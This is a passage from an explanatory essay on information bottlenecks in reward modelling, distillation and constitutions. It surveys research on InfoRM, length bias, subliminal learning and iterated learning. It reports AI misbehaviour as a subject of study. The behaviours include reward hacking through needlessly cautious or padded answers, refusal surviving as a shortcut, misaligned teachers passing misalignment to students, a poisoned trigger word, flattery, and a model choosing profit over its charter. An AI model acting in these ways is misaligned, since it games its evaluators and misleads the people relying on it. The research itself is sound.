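4. The usual preference loss pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.
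5. A penalty, multiplied by β, grows as the distributions from step 1 move away from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1).

Without the noise, a single exact number could store a whole answer in its digits. A dimension that always has mean 0 and spread 1 is pure noise, so it uses no bits and gives the scoring network no information. To pass anything on, the model has to move the mean or shrink the spread. For example, a mean of 2 with a spread of 0.5 uses 3.3 bits.

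This penalty is an upper bound on the second term of the objective. It applies to all information about the text, including the part that predicts the preference. Roughly, a feature stays only if it adds more than β bits about the label for each bit it takes up.

### InfoRM against an ordinary reward model

The team first ran simulations in which a model with seven billion parameters stood in for human graders, so that they could measure true quality. Smaller reward models learned from the larger model's choices. With an ordinary reward model, the language model's score kept rising while the true quality of its answers fell, especially when the team had reversed 25% of the labels. With InfoRM, both kept rising. When the language model was trained on prompts from Flan, which were unlike those in the reward model's training data, quality deteriorated badly with the ordinary reward model but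 stayed fairly stable with InfoRM.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models, using real human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged each pair of resulting answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of these pairings InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Language model | Against ordinary reward model, helpfulness | Against ordinary reward model, harmlessness | Against ordinary reward model with KL penalty, harmlessness |
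|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

InfoRM easily beat an ordinary reward model used without a KL penalty to restrain the language model. With the penalty added, the ordinary reward model did about as well as InfoRM on harmlessness, and it won more often than it lost with two of the four language models. On helpfulness, InfoRM still beat it by a wide margin with all four.

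The best evidence of breadth is the reward models' own accuracy. On new comparisons of the kind they had trained on, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model were about equally accurate in most cases. On four unfamiliar benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points and by about 2 on average. The gains are mostly small, but this pattern is what we would expect if bottlenecks broaden values.

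More compression isn't always better. In the 2024 experiments, Miao and colleagues varied β and the number of dimensions, and the language model did best on harmlessness at β = 0.1 with 128 dimensions. Some people hope that ten or so dimensions will be enough for human values, which is far fewer than 128, although the 128 dimensions may carry rather few bits because of the noise.

The compressed representation was also useful for detecting reward hacking. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers, which were needlessly cautious, off the point or repetitive. In InfoRM's representation, these answers lay far from those the language model had given before reinforcement learning, while normal answers stayed close to them. This held for all four language models on 15 datasets. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers weren't a reliable sign of hacking.

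They then subtracted reward for answers that were outliers, which turned InfoRM's two losses in the table into wins. This penalty wouldn't catch an answer with only a little padding, which might look normal, and it could lower the reward for an answer that was unusual because it was unusually good.

### When the preference for length survives

Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as filtering out information that is irrelevant to human preferences. But the objective contains only the preference labels, so InfoRM can filter out only information that doesn't help predict them, and a shortcut that predicts them well counts as relevant.

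Suppose a reward model uses one bit to record which answer is longer. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that bit is 0.1 bits. If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, knowing which is longer gives only 0.03 bits of information about the label, so the penalty leads the model to discard the length information. If the longer answer wins 80%, it gives 0.28 bits, and the model keeps it. The penalty and the information gained are equal when the longer answer wins about 68% of the comparisons.

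These figures assume that length is the only clue. With other clues available, the outcome depends on why longer answers win:

| Why longer answers win | What the penalty does |
|---|---|
| A weak coincidence in the training data | Removes length |
| They contain useful detail that the reward model can recognise | Can remove length, which adds nothing once the representation records the detail |
| They contain useful detail that the reward model can't recognise | Keeps length if it predicts well enough |
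| The graders like long answers | Keeps length if it predicts well enough |

Language models trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. This suggests that much of the ordinary reward model's bias toward length was of the first two kinds, but it doesn't show that InfoRM removed all of it.

The strength of the shortcut also varies between datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that length was an easy clue to the preferred answer in data made with Qwen and Gemma models, but not in data made with Olmo 2 models. *UNMASK* (2026) finds that length and formatting predict the labels in parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A good score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has stopped relying on length.

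Something similar may explain why InfoRM did less well on harmlessness, where answers still got worse late in training. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, so refusal probably predicts the labels well. If so, the penalty would do little to remove a general preference for refusing.

The penalty can also remove exceptions that people care about if those exceptions are too rare to justify the bits needed to encode them. For the same reason, MDL dropped the exception for patients who have asked not to hear a prognosis.

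### Other ways to choose what to discard

Developers can specify a shortcut to remove when the labels can't be used to identify it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that general compression like InfoRM's "cannot guarantee" that a bias is removed, because the objective doesn't refer to that bias. Their method trains a second network to predict, from the reward model's representation, which answer is longer, and trains the reward model to make this prediction harder. They report that the method reduces biases towards length, flattery and particular formats, and improves the resulting language models.

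This requires someone to know about the shortcut and how much of it is a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, since longer answers often contain more information, and notes that existing fixes often overcorrect. Its more modest goal is to keep length alone from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell with every extra token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty. The researchers also prove that developers cannot determine from any score on a fixed set of test answers whether a fix removed a bias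 or shifted it to another feature. To find out, developers have to train a language model on the corrected reward and check its answers for several biases at once. InfoRM's shorter answers could have a new, undetected fault of this kind.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries another criterion, whether a feature changes when the meaning doesn't. The researchers rephrased pairs of answers, keeping the content the same, until a reward model reversed its choice. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On harmlessness data, a classifier using the raw activations could hardly tell the rephrased pairs from the originals, with 51% to 56% accuracy across four reward models. With the sparse features, it was 92% to 95% accurate.

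Removing the features that the rephrasing had activated worked less well. In a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, removal restored 44% of the reversed choices. But the model now got 23% of the original pairs wrong, all of which it had got right before, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83% to 60%. A learned correction to the score, which removed no features, restored 33% of the reversed choices and left the benchmark result unchanged. Removal worked much better against a trigger word that attackers had planted by poisoning the training data. It restored 95% of the reversed choices with little harm to the model, probably because the trigger activated only a few features. Discarding information seems to work well when a shortcut is separate from everything else the model uses, but otherwise it seems to leave the model less able to tell better responses from worse ones.

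Developers could use this criterion to catch a shortcut that predicts the labels, such as answer length, because they can pad an answer without changing its content. But they have to decide which changes preserve the meaning, and graders may well disagree about whether "you may not have long" means the same to a patient as "you will die this year".

### Preferences that no single score can express

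Graders also disagree about which answers are best, and a reward model has to combine their choices into one score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a coarse representation affects this. They define excess loss as how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a model that knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. It splits into two parts:

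excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss is the information lost when the representation treats different answers as the same. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the preferences, as they appear through the representation, and those the scores predict.

Suppose three graders rank a full, a gentle and a brief answer to a patient:

| Grader | First | Second | Third |
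|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Gentle | Brief |
| 2 | Gentle | Brief | Full |
| 3 | Brief | Full | Gentle |

Each grader is consistent, but two out of three prefer full to gentle, two out of three prefer gentle to brief, and two out of three prefer brief to full. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because full would have to score above gentle, gentle above brief, and brief above full. A reward model does best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50% every time, which adds 0.08 bits of loss per comparison, all of it agreement cost.

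Now suppose the representation can't distinguish the full answer from the brief one. The gentle answer loses to one and beats the other, so it appears to win half the time against both. The cycle is no longer visible and the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is now 0.08 bits. The total is unchanged, so the coarse representation has hidden the disagreement without predicting anyone's choices better.

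Dong and colleagues found the same shift in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A representation that adds distinctions to a coarser one still allows the same scores, so its best possible total can't be higher. The apparent advantage of a moderate bottleneck over a wider one must therefore have come from how the researchers fitted the scores, not from discarding detail.

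Neither part of the loss measures how well the scores serve people in the minority. If 80% of graders prefer a frank prognosis and 20% a gentle one, a reward model that predicts exactly 80% has no excess loss. A language model trained to maximise the reward model's score would still learn to be frank with everyone.

InfoRM's kind of bottleneck can make this worse. Suppose some graders always choose the answer that mentions the hospital chaplain, and the rest have no preference. If the first group makes up 60% of graders, answers with the chaplain win 80% of the time, and the feature provides 0.28 bits of information about which answer wins. If the group makes up 10%, those answers win 55% of the time, and the feature provides only 0.007 bits. The group is a sixth of the size, but its preference provides about a fortieth as much information, because the information is roughly proportional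 to the square of the group's share. If the feature takes up one bit in the bottleneck, a penalty with β = 0.1 would keep the majority's preference and remove the minority's.

A wider channel would keep the feature, but a single score could give it a bonus of only 0.2 points. The pooled labels look the same whether one grader in ten cares strongly or everyone slightly prefers the chaplain. The personalised methods described earlier, which give each person their own weights on a few basic reward functions, can distinguish these cases if one of the basic functions covers what the minority cares about.

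## Values passed on through a teacher's outputs or a short text

A reward model trains another model only through its scores. Developers can also train a student model on a teacher model's outputs (distillation), or write down what they want and have a model turn the text into training examples. Outputs and texts usually hold far less information than a model's weights, so both are bottlenecks. If bottlenecks make values generalize more broadly, a student should learn its teacher's general values but not its quirks.

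### What repeated copying wears away

Distillation acts most clearly as a filter in self-distillation, where developers train a new model on the predictions of an old one with the same design. The new model often does better on unseen data, even though it has received no new information about the task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains how this can happen.

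In their setting, a learner looks for the smoothest curve whose average squared error on the training labels stays within a tolerance, ε. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, such as slow and fast waves. Each round of training multiplies the strength of pattern k by

d_k / (d_k + c)

where d_k is large for patterns that the smoothness rule favours, and c is a positive number that depends on ε and the labels. The factor is always below 1, and it is smallest for the patterns with the smallest d_k. Here is what happens to three patterns if c stays at 0.1 (in reality it changes from round to round):

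| d_k | Strength left after the first training | After two rounds of self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.08% |

Random errors in the labels affect all the patterns, including the weak ones, so the early rounds can remove more noise than useful detail. Later rounds remove useful detail too, and eventually the labels become so small that a flat line at zero is within the tolerance and the learner predicts zero everywhere. When Mobahi and colleagues tried this on 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth curve. They also ran long chains of self-distillation on image classifiers, for which the theory is only an approximation. Accuracy on new images again rose at first, then fell.

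Stopping training early doesn't have the same effect as self-distillation. Fresh models trained to the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different accuracy on new images. In the theory, a looser tolerance weakens the patterns but never concentrates the solution on a few of them, the way repeated rounds of self-distillation do.

For values, this predicts that learned values would improve at first and then become cruder. If honesty in general is a strong pattern and the exception for patients who don't want a prognosis is a weak one, a few rounds might remove the graders' occasional slips, and more rounds would remove the exception. But the smoothness rule determines which patterns are strong, regardless of their moral importance. A consistent mistake, such as the graders' preference for long answers, could be strong enough to outlast the exception.

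### How numbers can carry a love of owls

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also copy quirks that are not visible in the data. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came from the same original model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

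They called this subliminal learning. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher also made students give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the effect extends beyond harmless preferences.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step in the direction v, towards loving owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's answers to number prompts change when its weights change. The teacher's answers shift in proportion to Jv. If the student takes a small step to imitate them, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJv, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The overlap between the two movements is

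v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's new preference, whatever the prompts are about. It moves towards that preference unless the teacher's training left its answers to those prompts unchanged. The theorem covers only a small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can come to like owls from data that doesn't mention them. Suppose the model's liking for owls equals a, and its answer to a number prompt equals a + 2b. Training the teacher to love owls raises a by 1, so its answer also rises by 1. A student that learns to match the new answer by gradient descent raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.4, because b has twice as much influence on the answer. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by a fifth as much as the teacher's did.

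A second prompt might have an answer equal to 3a + b. The teacher's answer to it rises by 3, and the student can match both answers only by raising a by 1 and leaving b unchanged, so it acquires the whole preference. A different model might answer the first prompt with 2b − a. Learning the same number would *lower* its a by 0.2 and make it like owls less. Values can pass through data with no visible moral content because the same weights affect both the values and the data, but what a student learns from the data depends on how its own weights are connected to its answers.

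### How much the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer through numbers between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for two modern chat models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo also failed.

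But a shared start turns out to be helpful rather than essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal rose above that of every control student, and by how much. These are their results for the Pythia family:

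| What teacher and student shared | Share of runs above every control | Typical gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, sometimes passed preferences to each other. The gains were usually small, though a few were large. Some models were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse, so transfer could be much stronger in one direction than the other.

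Tang and colleagues also tested how simple the signal could be. They recorded how often the teacher began an answer with each number, then had an untrained copy of the model produce sequences in which every number was drawn at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. A closely matched student can therefore sometimes get most of a preference from a message as crude as a table of number frequencies.

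### When a tighter limit lets more through

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that restricting how much a student can change strengthened subliminal learning, which copies something nobody meant to teach, instead of preventing it. The students trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with all its weights trainable named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256.

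Other kinds of limit had a similar effect. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference. When the team penalized the size of its weights, the adapter acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter without a penalty, or more strongly. This differs from Drake and Eberstadt's results with insecure code, where a penalty during full fine-tuning only made the model learn less. Training on more new sequences also strengthened the transfer, but repeating the same ones didn't.

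Feng and colleagues suspect that limits push the student towards simpler solutions, and that these express the hidden preference more strongly. A single sentence about cats influenced the entire dataset, so a student with little freedom is more likely to fit the numbers by reproducing that sentence's effect, while one with more freedom can fit them piece by piece. The case for bottlenecks rests on the same reasoning, which seems to hold here, since the tighter limit produced a preference that carried over from numbers to animals. But that preference was a quirk of the teacher that the developers of a real student would have wanted to leave out.

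Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had found earlier that transfer was instead strongest at intermediate ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The weakness at the lowest ranks disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rates. Feng's group reported each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show how strong transfer can become rather than what ordinary settings would produce. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights, so it doesn't require adapters.

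Restricting what the teacher transmits doesn't reliably filter out its preference. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students learned to match a cat-loving teacher's internal activations on only k randomly chosen dimensions. The preference largely disappeared only when k was 1, and it stayed close to the teacher's level when k was 500 or more. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that giving the teacher fewer possible answers on the number task made transfer stronger. The effect was large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

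Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed on a hidden trait through scores alone. They had a judge model with the trait score a student's own answers, then trained the student on those scores with reinforcement learning. The trait stopped transferring when they removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. Scores can presumably pass on a trait because a model's answers already lean slightly towards or away from many traits, whereas the answers in Tan and colleagues' experiment almost never contained the secrets.

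### What the student actually learns

The acquired preference can be strong under the training prompt but much weaker under others. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In another student, most of the effect depended on the adapter's changes at a single word in the prompt, the name "Qwen". A customer-service model with a similar weakness could stop being honest if the hospital renamed it.

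The preference can also become less precise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer between similar ones, so a student can name a colour similar to its teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. They counted only answers containing the word "wolf", so their figures exclude these. More complicated attitudes may not transfer at all. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers given their bias through a prompt failed to pass on the view that "AI is superior to humans", which relates two things instead of favouring one.

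Students of owl-loving teachers may not learn to love owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies use teachers that favour the trait, so they can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to think of owls. A teacher that hated owls might also produce students that mention them often. A tendency to think of owls wouldn't be a value, since it wouldn't lead the student to pursue or avoid anything.

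Experiments with misaligned teachers are better evidence about values. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to misbehave on one kind of task, such as giving medical advice or summarising texts about finance. Students that started from the same well-behaved model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. In one version, the student wrote the answers itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, more so than students trained on text the teacher had written and about as much as students trained to match the teacher's full range of predictions.

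Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's influence from that of the data. When they kept the same teacher but switched to mathematics problems or to another model's answers, the amount of misalignment the student acquired changed. The teacher determined which tasks showed the most misalignment, usually the one it had learned to do badly. A teacher trained to give bad medical advice affected advice on other subjects more than it affected other medical tasks. Good behaviour spread in the same way, and a well-behaved teacher realigned a misaligned student. Checking the training text for harmful content therefore gives little protection if the teacher has bad values.

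### What a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation can be a much better filter if the student starts from random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, or training a model to stop showing an ability. The ability usually returns after a little fine-tuning, because unlearning hides it without removing it.

Researchers trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then taught the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions were nearly identical in both languages. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, so it had kept an ability that didn't show in its outputs. A student that started with random weights and learned from the same predictions picked up Korean about as slowly as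 the English-only model.

In practice, developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. The researchers therefore applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each resulting model into a fresh student. The students kept the wanted behaviour and relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. The same approach worked on models that had unlearned multiplication and division, but less well when the unlearning had gone badly. After unlearning, one teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, and its student relearned the forbidden operations more easily than the other students did.

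These results are compatible with subliminal learning, even though both kinds of student learn only from outputs. A student with the teacher's starting weights can turn a faint trace in the outputs into the teacher's preference, because its weights link the trace to the preference as the teacher's do. A fresh student lacks that link. The amount of information matters too. A pretrained student already knows what a cat is and needs only a small change to like them, whereas learning Korean takes far more information than an English-speaking teacher's outputs are likely to contain.

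A hidden bad value could fall between these two cases. If a model had learned to flatter people and later training had only suppressed this, a fresh student might copy the polite behaviour without the suppressed tendency. But a student that has learned from its teacher what flattery is might adopt it after learning very little more. Lee and colleagues also tested abilities rather than values.

Starting from scratch is also expensive, so the team tried a compromise in which they damaged the teacher's weights partially before repairing them by distillation:

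damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

A larger α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. β, which scales the noise, mattered less. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much computation. In a two-billion-parameter model, an α of 0.25 made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained it too little for it to recover.

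Discarding the old weights has a further drawback when the goal is to pass on values. The best argument for a tight limit is that it makes a model use good concepts it already has, and a student that starts from random weights has none. It would need a very large number of its teacher's outputs to learn what honesty is. A developer therefore probably can't have a student that is both unlikely to inherit hidden traits and able to learn from a short lesson.

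### Chains of teachers and learners

Models increasingly learn from models that learned from other models. Language researchers have studied chains like this for years and call the process iterated learning. In 2008, the linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues published experiments in which volunteers learned made-up words for 27 moving pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. A volunteer saw about half of the pictures with their words, then had to name all 27. The next volunteer in the chain of ten learned from those answers, including any mistakes.

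The words were random at first, so nobody could have guessed the ones they hadn't seen. After the languages had passed through several volunteers, they were much easier to learn, but mainly because they had lost most of their words. The bottleneck had produced broad, crude rules that were easy to pass on. In one language, for example, a single word came to cover everything that moved sideways.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the lessons: whenever a volunteer used the same word for several pictures, they left all but one of those pictures out of the next volunteer's lessons. The languages still became easier to learn, but now they kept their distinctions between pictures. In one language, the beginning of a word indicated the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement, so someone who had learned the parts could correctly name a picture they had never seen.

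Both experiments had about the same number of lessons, so the size of the bottleneck doesn't explain why only one set of languages became crude. The other set didn't because its experiment added a pressure against treating different things alike. The equivalent for values would be training that penalises a model for giving the same answer to a patient who wants a prognosis and one who doesn't. Without that penalty, a chain of models might settle on "always tell", which is just as easy to pass on.

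Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 where some chains must end. They assumed that every learner has the same prior, meaning the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any lessons. A learner sees data d from its predecessor, works out the probability of each hypothesis h given d, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It then produces data for the next learner. If the chance that a teacher holds h is equal to the prior P(h), the chance that the learner ends up with hypothesis h′ is

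Σ_d P(h′|d) × Σ_h P(d|h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d) = P(h′)

Once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there. If any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, every chain approaches the prior, whatever the first teacher believed.

Suppose models can learn either "help the person" or "please the rater", with a prior of 20% for helping. The first teacher wants to help. Each lesson is a single signal that is usually right about what the teacher wants. The table gives the probability that a later model still wants to help:

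| Number of models since the first teacher | Signal right 90% of the time | Signal right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% |
| 50 | 20% | 24% |

A wider channel delays the loss of the first teacher's value but doesn't prevent it. In the long run, the outcome depends only on the learners' prior, whatever the channel's width, which is the strongest form of the third view.

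The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the lesson outweighs the prior, so learners always believe the lesson. Because the signal is occasionally wrong, learners in the chain want to help half the time in the long run. If the signal is right only 75% of the time, the prior outweighs the lesson. The narrower channel then turns a modest bias into a certainty, and every learner wants to please the rater whatever the lesson was.

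Training a language model searches for weights with a low loss, which looks more like picking the best hypothesis than choosing one at random. If so, narrow channels should strengthen whatever the pretrained model leans towards, which would be good if it leans towards helping people. The theorem also assumes that learners get all their information from their predecessor. That assumption doesn't hold when developers keep adding examples from people or discard models that fail a test of the original value, so they needn't expect the learned values to return to the prior.

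### One principle or many

Text differs from a teacher's other outputs because people can read it and decide what to include. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges or revises answers according to written principles, and a model is then trained to produce the preferred answers. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of specific ones.

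That phrase takes 216 bits in ordinary text encoding. The largest models trained with it became generally harmless assistants and expressed no interest in power, although the principle doesn't mention power. So a very short text can lead to behaviour that covers many situations. But more detailed constitutions gave better control over particular kinds of harm, so the single principle seems to have been too crude to convey some distinctions.

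The largest models were the ones that could generalize from the short principle, which fits the idea that a short code needs a capable decoder. A model then uses the principle to make thousands of separate judgements, and the student learns from those. These judgements can contain far more than 216 bits, including the judging model's own habits, and Kim and Choi's results suggest that scores alone could pass those habits on. Del Pinal and colleagues, who used ethical theories as constitutions, had a Llama-based model revise the answers for their Mistral student. Hidden traits should pass less easily between such different models than when a model revises its own training data.

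Compression can also run in the other direction. In 2024, Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced a method called inverse constitutional AI, which looks for a few written principles that explain a set of human choices:

1. A language model reads pairs of answers and suggests principles that could explain why people preferred one.
2. The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
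3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, which shows how often it agrees with people's choices.
4. The principles that predict the choices best become the constitution.

A model that has only the constitution then tries to reproduce the original choices. Its errors measure fairly directly what the short text left out, though some come from misreading a principle. The method keeps whatever predicts the choices, so it has the same weakness as a bottleneck in a reward model. If people usually chose the longer answer, "prefer the longer answer" could become a principle, while an exception found in two pairs out of a thousand almost certainly wouldn't. But a person can notice and delete the length principle, which is much harder to do with a direction in a network's activations.

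### Longer constitutions and written reasons

Anthropic has moved towards longer texts. Its 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 constitution for Claude has more than 20,000 words, and much of it explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave as it describes. It includes a few absolute rules, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, but Anthropic otherwise prefers judgement to rules, partly because of the worry mentioned earlier about a rigid rule on professional help.

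The text is still a narrow channel, so this is not a rejection of bottlenecks. At the 3 bits per token used in an earlier example, 20,000 words take about 80,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter that Tan and colleagues tested could store more than ten times as much.

Explaining the reasons for rules may also use those bits efficiently. Suppose a hospital's disclosure rules have 20 exceptions and each takes 80 bits to write, or 1,600 bits in total. An explanation of why patients should control what they hear might take 300 bits and allow a good reader to work out 15 of the exceptions. Writing out the other five would bring the total to 700 bits. The explanation could also cover cases that nobody thought to list, such as a patient who wants to know the treatment options but not the odds. A poor reader would get much less from the explanation and might be better off with the list.

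It is less clear whether language models are good enough readers. Del Pinal and colleagues' study was not designed to compare constitutions of different lengths, or constitutions with and without reasons. Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading ships gives some indirect evidence, since describing charter clauses worked less well than demonstrating them, and one model quoted its charter but chose profit anyway. A long constitution gives a model more to quote as well as more to understand, and worked examples may improve its behaviour in new situations more than the same number of words of explanation.
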